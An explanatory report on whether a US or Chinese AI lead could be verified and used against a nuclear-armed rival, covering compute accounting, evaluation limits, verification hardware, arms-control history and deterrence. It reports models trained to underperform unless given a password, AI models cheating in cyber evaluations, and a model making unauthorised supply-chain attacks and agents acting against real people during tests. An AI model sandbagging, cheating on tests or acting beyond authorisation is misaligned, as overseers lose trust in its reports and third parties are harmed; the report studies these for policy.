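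Even a rival that knew a site was training a model could not work out the model's abilities from the chips. At the recent pace of software progress, a developer whose unpublished methods are a year ahead of the published ones gets three times as much effective compute from the same chips. If a rival counted the chips exactly but couldn't tell whether the developer's methods were a year ahead or a year behind, its highest estimate of effective compute would be nine times its lowest. To narrow that range, it would have to test the model.

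### Why a test score is a lower limit

A model's test score depends partly on its harness, the software that gives the model tools and controls how much of its earlier work it can still see. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, consists of small game-like environments whose rules the player has to work out. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation reported two scores for the model on the same day in September. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, which is the same for every developer, and 99.9 per cent with a harness that used context-management features designed by OpenAI.

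The lower score, from the standard harness, is better for ranking developers because they all get the same tools. But a government that fears breakout wants to know the most a model can do when its owner uses it, and an inspector with the standard harness would have underestimated that by 37 points. Both scores came from the same model, so equipment that monitored every training run in OpenAI's data centres would have recorded nothing to explain the difference.

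Tests also stop being informative once models approach the maximum score. The best model scored about 0.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 when it came out in March 2026, but the benchmark was nearly solved six months later. METR has a similar problem with its time horizon, which measures the length of task a model has a 50 per cent chance of completing, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A model that could do a week's work and one that could do three months' work would both come out as "more than 16 hours", although the difference might decide whether a state had a usable lead.

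Longer tests are expensive to make, because someone has to measure how long each task takes people. If a test had 50 tasks that each took a skilled person three months, a single human attempt at each would require more than 12 years of work.

An owner could also deliberately train a model to hide what it can do. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. Further training on a few good example answers often brought the hidden ability back. An inspector could use the same method, but would need to retrain the model, which is far more access than most owners would allow. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, call reliable testing of models trained to underperform "a very difficult open problem".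 They add that states would struggle to list every dangerous ability in advance, and an inspector can't test for an ability that nobody has thought of.

### What one side can learn alone

Anyone can test a model whose developer has released its weights. The tester can choose the harness, remove the safeguards and train the model further, and the developer can't observe or prevent any of this. American government testers have examined DeepSeek's open-weight models, and Chinese agencies can do the same with American ones. But these tests only measure a model the developer had by the day of release, and breakout is more likely to depend on one it kept in-house.

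Closed models, which run on the developer's own servers, are harder for a foreign government to test. The tester needs an account, and the developer can read the questions, block the account or change the model without notice. Safeguards may also hide the abilities that matter most, as they do in the public version of Anthropic's Fable 5. Outsiders can't test an unreleased model unless its owner agrees.

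For now this arrangement favours the United States, because China's best models have open weights more often than America's do. That advantage will shrink if Chinese developers stop releasing their weights.

Tests run by one state also convince only that state. If Beijing published reassuring test results for its own models, Washington would wonder what it had left out. A shared evaluation, with methods and results that both states accept, would have to protect both states' secrets. The developer would not want to hand over its weights, and the tester could not share its questions in advance because the developer could train the model to pass or fail them. In fields such as cyberattack and biological weapons, the questions themselves may reveal what the tester's government knows.

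### What a full set of checks would involve

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper for the research organisation RAND, divides verification into four tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that a declared model came from the training its owner describes, and that it has the properties its owner claims. They also have to account for all the computing in known data centres, and make sure nobody is hiding a large stock of chips elsewhere. The paper proposes six sources of evidence, or "layers", each of which could in principle be enough on its own to verify an agreement.

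| Layer | How it would work | Readiness in 2025 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep a protected log of their own activity | Some features already common; use for verification needs research | Supplier may be untrustworthy; insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices vetted by both sides copy the data passing between chips | Needs research; could fit existing chips | Strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
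| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar instruments check how much work the chips did | Needs research; could fit existing chips | Operators might fake the declared work |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through a protected channel | Ready to set up | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Simple, with precedents | Some people lie well |
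| National intelligence | Each state spies on the other | Already in use | Hard to prove a finding to a third party |

Baker and colleagues found a plausible solution to every technical obstacle they identified, but many of the devices needed do not exist yet or have never faced a determined attacker. Until researchers make substantial progress, operators could probably evade the first three verification layers. The other layers could provide some assurance with little preparation.

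The paper describes the six layers as largely independent. This seems least true of whistleblowing, interviews and spying, because the first two and much of the third rely on an insider to reveal the violation. If each had a 40 per cent chance of exposing a violation and the chances were independent, at least one would expose it 78 per cent of the time. But a small, loyal team could defeat all three by keeping the secret.

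The proposals also cover only large-scale computing, which Baker and colleagues define as thousands of AI chips working for several months. That includes training a leading model, but it may not include a short round of extra training that unlocks a hidden ability, and a better harness needs no training at all. Even if a state proved that it had kept a model below a training limit, the model could still be dangerous, because the rule may not limit the right thing.

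### Recording and replaying a cluster's work

Several of these checks depend on repeating part of what a data centre claims to have done. The developer records its program and data, and saves copies of the model's weights at intervals during training. Inspectors pick some segments of the run at random, repeat them on a smaller cluster that both sides have secured, and check whether each segment turns the earlier weights into the later ones. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) described an early version in which the chips themselves would occasionally save copies of the weights for inspectors to retrieve.

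Inspectors need to repeat only a small part of the work. If a share f of the segments is false and they check n segments at random, then

**chance of missing every false segment = (1 − f)^n**

If one segment in a hundred is false, inspectors who check 300 segments have a 5 per cent chance of missing every false one. If only one in a thousand is false, they would need to check about 3,000 to keep the chance that low.

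Inspectors can check a computation by repeating it only if an honest repetition gives the same result. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different answer, and these differences can grow. Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab gave an open model the same prompt 1,000 times with its deliberate randomness switched off and got 80 different responses (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 2025). After they rewrote some of the arithmetic routines, all 1,000 matched, though the model ran more slowly. Training on thousands of chips is harder to repeat exactly than running a finished model. If inspectors have to accept near matches, a cheater can try to make false results close enough to pass.

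A perfect match proves only that the declared work took place. To rule out undeclared work in the same building, inspectors must compare the declared total with what the chips could have done, which requires a good estimate of how efficiently the chips run. If an operator claims its chips reach 35 per cent of their peak speed in training when they really reach 40 per cent, an eighth of the work would be undeclared. In a research fleet the size of OpenAI's at the end of 2025, that eighth would be equivalent to about 109,000 H100 chips, slightly more than the largest hidden site considered in the previous section. A state might therefore find it easier to cheat inside a declared facility than to build a secret one.

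A full record of the traffic between chips would itself be a security risk, because it would contain the model's weights and much of the training method. Both sides would have to guard it as closely as the model.

### Proving a claim without handing over the model

The flexHEG design by Petrie and colleagues would put each AI chip in a sealed enclosure with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. If someone tries to open the enclosure, the device erases the secret key it uses to sign its reports, so it can no longer produce valid ones.

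The two states could then run a shared evaluation inside the enclosure. They would first agree on the testing program. The model's owner would load the encrypted model, and the rival would load its encrypted questions. The hardware would run the test and sign a single result, such as whether the score was below an agreed limit. Neither side would see the other's material. Devices could also combine their records to show that a training run had used less than a certain amount of compute, without revealing the exact amount.

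The hardware could prove that a particular model got a particular score, but not that its owner had no better model. To rule that out, inspectors would have to account for the owner's other chips. The method would also have the weaknesses of ordinary tests, including that a model can be trained to underperform. Petrie and colleagues think the same hardware might be able to check for such training, but that this would be very difficult to do while keeping the training private.

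They are confident that some version of the design is technically feasible, though early versions may have to be less secure and handle only simpler rules. Part of the technology is already available in some commercial AI chips, which can keep data encrypted while a job is running, but in April 2025 this did not yet work for jobs spread over several chips. A device for use between rivals would also have to resist a government with physical possession of it and years to take it apart.

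Replacing the existing chips would also take years. If the world's stock of AI compute grew 2.5-fold a year and every new chip had the protection from now on, unprotected chips would still make up about a sixth of the total after two years. That is several times the largest share the AI Futures Project thought China could divert under a deal.

### Who would trust the equipment?

Each state would have to rely on equipment that the other might have designed, built or altered. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that there were any. Washington would have the same worry about monitoring features in a Huawei chip. Publishing the design would let both sides look for flaws in it, but they would still have to confirm that the factory had followed it. Baker and colleagues say researchers have yet to solve the problem of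 checking a scan of a finished chip against its published design.

Equipment that can verify compliance with a rule can often enforce the rule too, which makes the equipment more dangerous. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips could stop working unless they receive regular software updates, for example every three months. A state that controlled the updates could shut down its rival's data centres. Both papers propose requiring several parties to approve such steps, but each party might then be able to block an urgent security fix during a crisis.

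From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA tried something similar for nuclear inspections. They developed instruments that would measure a sealed container of weapon material and show only a red or green light, so that inspectors would learn nothing about the weapon's design. The owner had to be sure the instrument leaked no secrets, and the inspectors had to be sure nobody had rigged the light, but whoever had last been alone with the instrument could have altered it. Engineers demonstrated prototypes, but the two governments never put the system into use.

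### Inspection and secrecy

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman think this tension explains a great deal of history. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), they start from the fact that arms races are wasteful. Two rivals could often agree to keep the same balance of power with fewer weapons and save the money, yet states have seldom done so. Coe and Vaynman's explanation is that a state must reveal enough for its rival to be sure it is complying, but not so much that the rival could use the information against it. Put simply, an agreement is possible only if

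**access needed to detect cheating < access the inspected state can safely allow**

They find evidence for this in great-power competition between the world wars, the Cold War, and Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War. These arms races account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries. UN inspectors had unusually wide access in Iraq, and in January 1999 American newspapers reported that Washington had used the inspections to spy on Saddam Hussein's government. By contrast, the first American-Soviet limits on strategic missiles, in 1972, applied to launchers, which each side could count from space without entering the other's territory.

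AI capabilities are difficult to verify because satellites reveal so little about a model that inspectors would need a lot of access. A developer can safely allow very little, because anyone who copies the weights has the model. Letting an inspector photograph a missile doesn't carry the same risk.

Sealed hardware and replay on a secured cluster would relax this constraint by letting inspectors learn more while exposing less. If the equipment worked, it would remove most of the risk of theft. Disclosing the result would still be dangerous, and encryption could not prevent that because the result is itself the sensitive information. Suppose a trusted device showed that State A's model could find and exploit software flaws at a level that State B's could not. B would learn that it was behind and might feel pressure to act before the gap grew, while A would learn that B was vulnerable.

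Accounting for compute carries a risk, because an attacker could use a complete list of data centres to choose targets. The risk is smaller than it would be for mobile missiles, since large data centres are already easy to find.

The new methods are therefore much better suited to states that have agreed on a common limit than to states racing without one. If both states had agreed to stay below a certain level, each could prove that it had done so without revealing how far below it was. No such limit exists in late 2026, so a state that wanted to reassure its rival would have to prove how large its lead was, or that it had none. Coe and Vaynman would expect the state to hide that information.

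### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China now have an official dialogue on AI, but neither government has announced anything that would let either verify the other's capabilities. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent lead the talks. They held the first session around the trade consultations of 20 to 23 September, according to a Chinese Commerce Ministry statement in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*.

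At the end of President Xi's state visit that week, the two governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are almost identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Both governments promise to exchange views on risks and benefits, but neither passage mentions inspections, test results or limits. Before the summit, Trump had said of AI that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

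An incident channel lets governments exchange statements but doesn't supply evidence that they are true. After an accident, it could help the receiving government work out sooner what had happened, if that government believed the explanation. But a government in the middle of a dash could use the same channel to mislead. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche considered what might happen if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, as OpenAI's agents had got into an Australian government data portal. He thought it unclear how either government would assure the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack. An investor quoted in the same article asked whether the text defined an "incident" and who would staff each end of the channel.

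Bessent came closest to discussing verification in a speech on 10 November, when he said he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If American and Chinese testers used similar methods, each could better understand the other's published results. But exchanging methods would give neither side access to the other's models, and tests before release would not cover a model that its developer never meant to release. In September Bessent had also suggested discussing AI agents that escape control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Both states fear these dangers, so they are easier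 to discuss than a lead that one state might use against the other.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account, reports that Xi called for closer communication on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. The leaders also agreed to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability", a term Beijing uses to cover trade and Taiwan as well as weapons. The account does not mention testing or inspection.

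The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had made a more specific agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI and that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. According to VOA, no written statement from the talks included this. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that more than a week later neither government had explained how it would work. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi had made a narrower commitment to human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House put it in writing.

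Both commitments are hard to check. An outside observer can't see whether an officer approved a strike, and a military could change the software within minutes. Petrie and colleagues considered building monitoring chips into weapons such as drones, but thought it would be very difficult to prevent the chips from being swapped out once a conflict began.

Trump has sent mixed signals about going further. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report that Trump said both leaders want regulations. But VOA reported that in Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Kyle Chan of Brookings told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

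The next session of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to udn's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, and Trump and Xi were expected to meet again in Miami in December. The two sides could try a first shared evaluation without new hardware by running the same tests on a model whose weights are already public and comparing the results. Neither would have to expose its own model, and they would learn from any disagreement over the scores which methods they still had to settle.

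## What would make a lead usable against a nuclear-armed rival?

Even a shared evaluation that both governments trusted would show only how well a model performs on tests. To have a usable lead, the state that holds the model must also turn that performance into an advantage over a rival that could retaliate with nuclear weapons. That advantage could be an edge below the nuclear threshold (in cyberattack, drones or intelligence), the ability to disarm the rival's nuclear forces, or economic growth too fast for the rival to match.

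In each case someone has to turn the model's output into a design or a plan, build whatever it needs, and make it work against an opponent who is trying to stop it. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, quotes Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, who thinks AI's military impact depends less on the technology than on "the assimilation process".

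| Route | Find or design | Build and install | Make it work in the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Hours to weeks to find flaws | Days to months to get inside the target | Access must stay hidden until use |
| Intelligence analysis | Weeks to adapt a model | Months to connect it to secret data | Months before commanders rely on it |
| Drones | Weeks to months | One to several years to set up factories | Months to years to train units |
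| Tracking every submarine | Unknown, may need new science | Perhaps a decade for ocean-wide sensors | Years of trials |
| Near-perfect missile defence | Unknown | A decade or more | No full-scale test possible |
| Economic growth | Months to years for firms to adopt AI | Years to build factories and power plants | Years to turn output into forces |

These times are rough judgements, and the best guide to them is how long military programmes take now. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper from the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, notes that the United States began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031. Even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade.

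### Advantages below the nuclear threshold

Cyberattack is the fastest route because the model's output is itself the weapon. Some of the best public evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tells models to take over simulated networks. Its main test, "The Last Ones", simulates a corporate network with four subnetworks and around 20 machines, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The model starts with a foothold in the network but no passwords. It must complete 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours.

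Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. In 3 of 10 attempts, that version also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no earlier model had completed. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

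AISI also measures the length of the cyber tasks that a model can complete 80 per cent of the time, in expert working time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend. They did so well on the longest tasks that AISI could not measure their limits.

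Extra compute also helps. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on the two networks and found that multiplying the compute a model could use while working brought a similar gain each time, with no sign of levelling off. A state with more chips could therefore get more out of the same model.

Later models have gone further. The security firm Irregular worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra on challenges built from real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI classed Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its framework for deciding which safeguards a model needs. The framework's April 2025 version set this level for models that could find and exploit serious flaws in many well-defended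 real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. The designation is OpenAI's judgement of its own model and does not establish that Astra could disable a particular country's military networks.

AISI's simulations can't establish that either. The networks have no defensive software or staff watching for intruders, and a model isn't penalized for setting off an alarm. A model that fails seven times out of ten can try again, while a real defender might discover the first attempt and close the route. The model also starts inside the network, although getting in may be the hardest part of attacking a military system with no internet connection. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* calls for tests with active defenders, and the British government's *When AI leaves the lab* warns that synthetic environments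 give only a limited understanding of real-world use.

The lead in this field may also be short. In July 2026 AISI found that the Chinese open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The lag had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. But AISI cautioned that open models might not repeat the more recent jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

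Drones and better targeting take longer to field because someone has to manufacture the equipment. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon notes that early use of drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine hold back Russian advances. AI-assisted targeting, he adds, might similarly help China disable American forces in the first stage of an attack on Taiwan. He guesses that the technology will favour the defender once both sides have it, because attacking troops have to expose themselves as they cross open ground.

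An intelligence advantage could come sooner, because governments already hold more data than their analysts can read. Pruet and colleagues suggest that a model might also work out a rival's technical secrets without stealing anything. Outside researchers independently discovered public-key cryptography, a way to encrypt messages without first sharing a secret key, years after British government mathematicians had discovered it in secret. A capable enough model might similarly rediscover a hidden weapon design.

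Any of these advantages could decide a limited conflict, so a state that wanted only to win such a conflict might find its lead usable. But the loser would still have its nuclear weapons, so the winner would have to stop before it threatened anything the loser would risk nuclear war to protect.

### How retaliation limits a lead

Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment think a rival's secure ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons limits what any AI lead can achieve. In a podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez, recorded in November 2025, they argued that disputes between nuclear powers depend less on which side is stronger than on which side cares more and will run a greater risk of escalation. Winter-Levy gave the example that the United States has limited leverage over Russia on issues Russia considers vital, even though the American economy is about 15 times larger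 and American conventional forces are far superior.

Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side could win even if it cared less about the result. He compares conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which the bids are nuclear risk, so a side that is losing on the battlefield can still raise its bid.

An AI lead would remove this ceiling only if it took away the rival's ability to retaliate. Lalwani lists three ways to do that: destroy all the rival's weapons before they can be launched, disable the networks that carry the order to launch, or build missile defences good enough to stop whatever the rival fires.

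### Finding submarines

Missile submarines are usually the hardest part of an arsenal to destroy because an attacker must search tens of millions of square miles of ocean to find them. Seawater blocks radar almost completely, so navies rely mainly on sound. Only low-frequency sound travels far, and the sea distorts it. Modern submarines make very little noise, and commercial shipping makes the background louder every year. According to Winter-Levy, nuclear submarines are so hard to detect that they sometimes collide with each other.

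AI might help a state find its rival's submarines by combining data from thousands of sensors and picking out faint patterns that people would miss. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) reports the argument that networks of uncrewed aircraft, ships and underwater vehicles could do much of the searching. AI could also help the state hack into the systems its rival uses to track and communicate with those submarines.

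Superconducting sensors would be a bigger change. They can detect the tiny disturbance a metal hull makes in the Earth's magnetic field, but they need extreme cold. A material that superconducts at higher temperatures would make them much easier to deploy at sea. Researchers are using generative AI to look for one, though Pruet and colleagues say nobody has yet confirmed a breakthrough.

The defender can cheaply make its submarines harder to find by jamming sensors, feeding them false data, or playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Fearon reports one suggestion that, if submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could move theirs into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy ships could not follow.

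### The odds of finding all of them

An attacker has to find every submarine at about the same time. If it finds each of n submarines with probability p, and each search succeeds or fails independently, then

**chance of finding all of them = p^n**

For a rival with 10 submarines, this gives:

| Chance of finding each submarine | Chance of finding all 10 | Average number missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 35% | 1 |
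| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |
| 0.999 | 99% | 0.01 |

An attacker with a 90 per cent chance of finding each of 10 submarines will miss at least one almost two times out of three. It must also destroy the submarines it finds. If it has a 99 per cent chance of finding each one and sinks 95 per cent of those it finds, its chance of destroying all 10 is only 54 per cent.

Searches that rely on a new sensing method would not be independent, because they would all depend on the same physics, software and communication links. Suppose the method has a 90 per cent chance of finding every submarine and a 10 per cent chance of finding none. Each submarine still has a 0.9 chance of discovery, and the average number missed is still one. But the attacker's chance of finding all 10 rises from 35 per cent to 90 per cent, so a defender that assumed independence would badly underestimate its danger.

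The attacker might still hold back, because shared weaknesses also make failure much worse. When searches are independent, an attacker that fails has usually missed one or two submarines, but if the searches all depend on one method and it fails, all 10 survive. Winter-Levy says a single submarine can carry up to 200 warheads, enough to deprive the attacker of any meaningful victory. The defender may also find one countermeasure, such as a better decoy, that protects the whole fleet.

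### Mobile missiles, command systems and missile defence

China has missile submarines, but it keeps most of its warheads on land, and some of its missiles travel by road. Crews hide the launchers under bridges and netting or in tunnels, and move them in short bursts, often at night or under cloud. Finding these launchers is a more promising problem for AI than finding submarines, because much of the work is recognising patterns in data that governments already collect. The United States probably has large amounts of satellite imagery and intercepted signals that its analysts can't get through. Beijing also shows its launchers at parades, which gives foreign analysts pictures to train a model on. A good model could greatly reduce the area an attacker had to search and bomb.

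*A Stable Nuclear Future?* stresses that the attacker still has to find all the launchers and track them until its weapons arrive. Decoys, road netting and faster vehicles make this harder, and none requires advanced AI. In a crisis, the defender could also attack the satellites used for tracking. If an attacker had an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, it would destroy them all only 37 per cent of the time.

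Better image analysis could give a rival less warning than any other disarming method. New underwater sensors or missile interceptors require construction that outsiders can see. A better program for analysing existing data may leave no outward sign, so a state might not know that its launchers had become easier to find.

Command systems may be more exposed than the weapons. Some leaders have bunkers 700 metres underground, but they need communications to reach their forces, and an attacker that cut those links could delay retaliation. The effect would probably be temporary, so Fearon thinks the attacker would have to follow up by destroying the weapons or overthrowing the government. Defenders can disconnect more of their systems from outside networks, use printed code tables that nobody can hack, and arrange for retaliation without orders from the top. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future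 of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) describes the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, which by most accounts would have passed launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and got no answer from the General Staff. Such a system makes an attack on the leadership less useful but raises the risk of war by mistake.

A missile defence would have to be almost perfect. If it stopped 99 per cent of 500 warheads, five would still get through. Attackers can add decoys, use hypersonic missiles that change course unpredictably, or avoid missiles altogether. Russia developed Poseidon, a long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently partly because it was concerned about American missile defences. Fearon adds that a desperate state could smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's cities in advance, much as criminals smuggle drugs.

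An attacker could combine a surprise strike that destroys most of the arsenal with missile defences that intercept the rest. This is more plausible than either method working perfectly, but it would still be very difficult. If one submarine survived and fired 200 warheads at a defence that stopped 95 per cent of them, 10 would reach their targets.

### Could faster science overtake the defences?

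The case for a secure deterrent assumes that defenders can adapt in time. Pruet and colleagues doubt that present plans allow for this. They ask what would happen if, by 2030, AI made undersea sensing advance ten times as fast as before. The next ten years would then bring a century of progress at the old rate:

**10 years × 10 = 100 years of progress by 2040**

By 2040, sensors would be as good as planners had expected them to be in about 2130. The United States intends to use its Columbia-class submarines until late this century. Before the last of the twelve had entered service, sensors would therefore have reached a level that planners had expected about fifty years after the submarines retired.

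Pruet and colleagues assume the tenfold rate and don't claim to predict it. They acknowledge that very few studies have measured how much AI speeds up science, and quote experts who think it could slow some fields by encouraging researchers to keep using flawed theories. Generous and colleagues give past examples of sudden progress, including the AI system AlphaFold. Between 1994 and 2016, the accuracy of predictions for the most complex proteins rose from about 14 per cent to 32 per cent. They calculate that at that rate, researchers would have needed until the 2070s to reach the accuracy AlphaFold achieved within a few years. Jason Pruet is an author of both papers, so they are not fully independent evidence.

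Generous and colleagues also explain why AI might find a weakness that people had missed. They estimate that a small team of experts might spend a million dollars to produce one promising but unlikely idea for breaking a code. AI agents could generate and test a thousand ideas for a few hundred dollars. At about 30 cents each, the agents' ideas would be worth trying even if each were about three million times less likely to succeed than the experts' idea.

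This works only where an answer is easy to check. A computer can quickly check whether a new algorithm has broken a code. Generous and colleagues put new methods of identifying undersea vehicles in the same class. That seems optimistic for a rival's submarines. An attacker could test a sensor against its own fleet, but it would not know how the sensor performed against a quieter foreign submarine until it had another way to locate that submarine. A model may find a promising material in an afternoon, but engineers would still need to manufacture it, build the sensors and place them across an ocean.

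The two sides disagree mainly about whether a state would act in time to preserve its ability to retaliate, and less about whether it could. Generous and colleagues recommend preparing many different ways to retaliate, including designs the United States developed but never deployed. They think constant innovation could probably keep retaliation unacceptable to any aggressor, though it might start an arms race. Winter-Levy accepts that if AI advances faster than states adapt, it could create periods of dangerous vulnerability.

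What would make a lead usable may depend on the type of nuclear force. Launchers on land are at risk from software that an attacker could introduce within months, but their owner can respond quickly with netting and decoys. Submarines take a decade or more to replace, but an attacker would need years to fill the ocean with sensors. The defender is in most danger where the attacker can improve through software alone and the defender has to replace large machines.

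### Why a leader may not trust the weapon

Nobody can rehearse a disarming strike on the actual target. An attacker can test each missile and sensor separately and simulate the rest, but the simulation will depend on guesses about the rival's decoys, procedures and hidden weapons. Lalwani imagines an adviser telling the president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with certainty. The president would have to decide whether to believe the claim, and then whether to launch hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons because of it.

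A simple calculation shows how sure the president would need to be. Let G be the gain from a successful strike and L the loss from a failed one, both compared with not attacking. The strike is worth attempting only if

**chance of success > L / (L + G)**

If failure would be 100 times as bad as success would be good, the chance of success has to exceed 99 per cent to justify acting. Better sensors may not be enough to reach that threshold, because a leader who sees a 5 per cent chance that the whole system rests on a mistake can't be more than 95 per cent confident that it will work, however well it performs in simulation.

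Recent tests give leaders reasons for such doubt. AISI found models cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, so a high score may not show that a model can do the intended task. In simulations, it found that GPT-6 Astra attacked software supply chains without authorisation more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software from a supplier, and it can spread to many other users. During a routine test at AISI, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. A government that used such a model against a nuclear power would have to worry that the model might hit a neutral country, or disable a warning system and make a limited attack look like the start of a nuclear one.

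Uncertainty about whether a system works doesn't always make a government cautious. Horowitz describes a common cycle in which users first expect too much of a new technology and later trust it too little. A government in the first phase might believe its system worked when it didn't. Militaries are often slow to adopt new tools, which offers some protection, but a leader who thought time was short might overrule them.

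The holder could try to coerce its rival without attacking. The rival would have to believe that the holder could disarm it, but any proof would help the rival find a counter. If the holder revealed the position of one submarine, for example, the rival would move the rest and look for the sensor. During its atomic monopoly, the United States could point to real bombs and still got limited political use out of them.

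### Outgrowing a rival

An AI lead might instead make one country so much richer that its rival could not compete. Pruet and colleagues think new general-purpose technologies and long-run economic strength have often changed the balance of power more than particular weapons. For example, clocks accurate enough for navigation at sea first served merchant shipping, then helped European navies reach nations that had been safe from them.

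Fearon argues that nuclear weapons greatly weakened the link between wealth and conquest. North Korea has less than half the population of South Korea and a tiny economy, but its nuclear forces make it very hard to invade. The United States is vastly richer but has not persuaded North Korea to give those forces up.

Growth would also take time to produce a large gap. Suppose two economies start at the same size, and one grows by 10 per cent a year while the other grows by 3 per cent. The faster one would need about 41 years to become 15 times larger, the present ratio between the United States and Russia. It would need 14 years if it grew by 25 per cent a year, and about four if it doubled every year. Judging by the Russian case, even a 15-fold advantage would not let it dictate terms.

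Some models do predict very fast growth. Pruet and colleagues cite an Epoch AI model in which AI doubles world productivity in three years if human-level AI requires a training run only 2,500 times larger than the largest so far. Training runs have recently grown four- to fivefold a year, and at that rate developers would reach that size in about five years, though in the model productivity starts to rise before AI can do every job. Such growth would benefit the leader most if the rival could not copy the technology, but the gap between American and Chinese models is currently a matter of months.

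The larger military effect would come from what the extra wealth could buy. A country with a much bigger industrial base could afford to fill the oceans with sensors and build missile defences on a scale no country can afford today. Growth could therefore eventually let it disarm a rival. But the sensors and interceptors would take years to build, and the rival could see the work and add launchers and decoys the whole time.

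## What would a rival do if it feared a breakout?

Adding launchers and decoys takes time. A government that thought it had less time might try to catch up, steal the leader's methods, spread out its own data centres, bring in allies or bargain. It might also damage the leader's project, or go to war to stop it. War is the hardest of these to explain, because it harms both sides so much that a deal should nearly always be better for both.

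### Why a promise of restraint is worth little

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) argues that if fighting destroys part of what two states are arguing over, there should be a division that both would prefer to war. He found two main reasons why level-headed governments might still fail to agree on one. Each has private knowledge of its own strength and resolve, and a reason to bluff about it. And even when both can see a good bargain, they may have no way of holding each other to it, which political scientists call a commitment problem.

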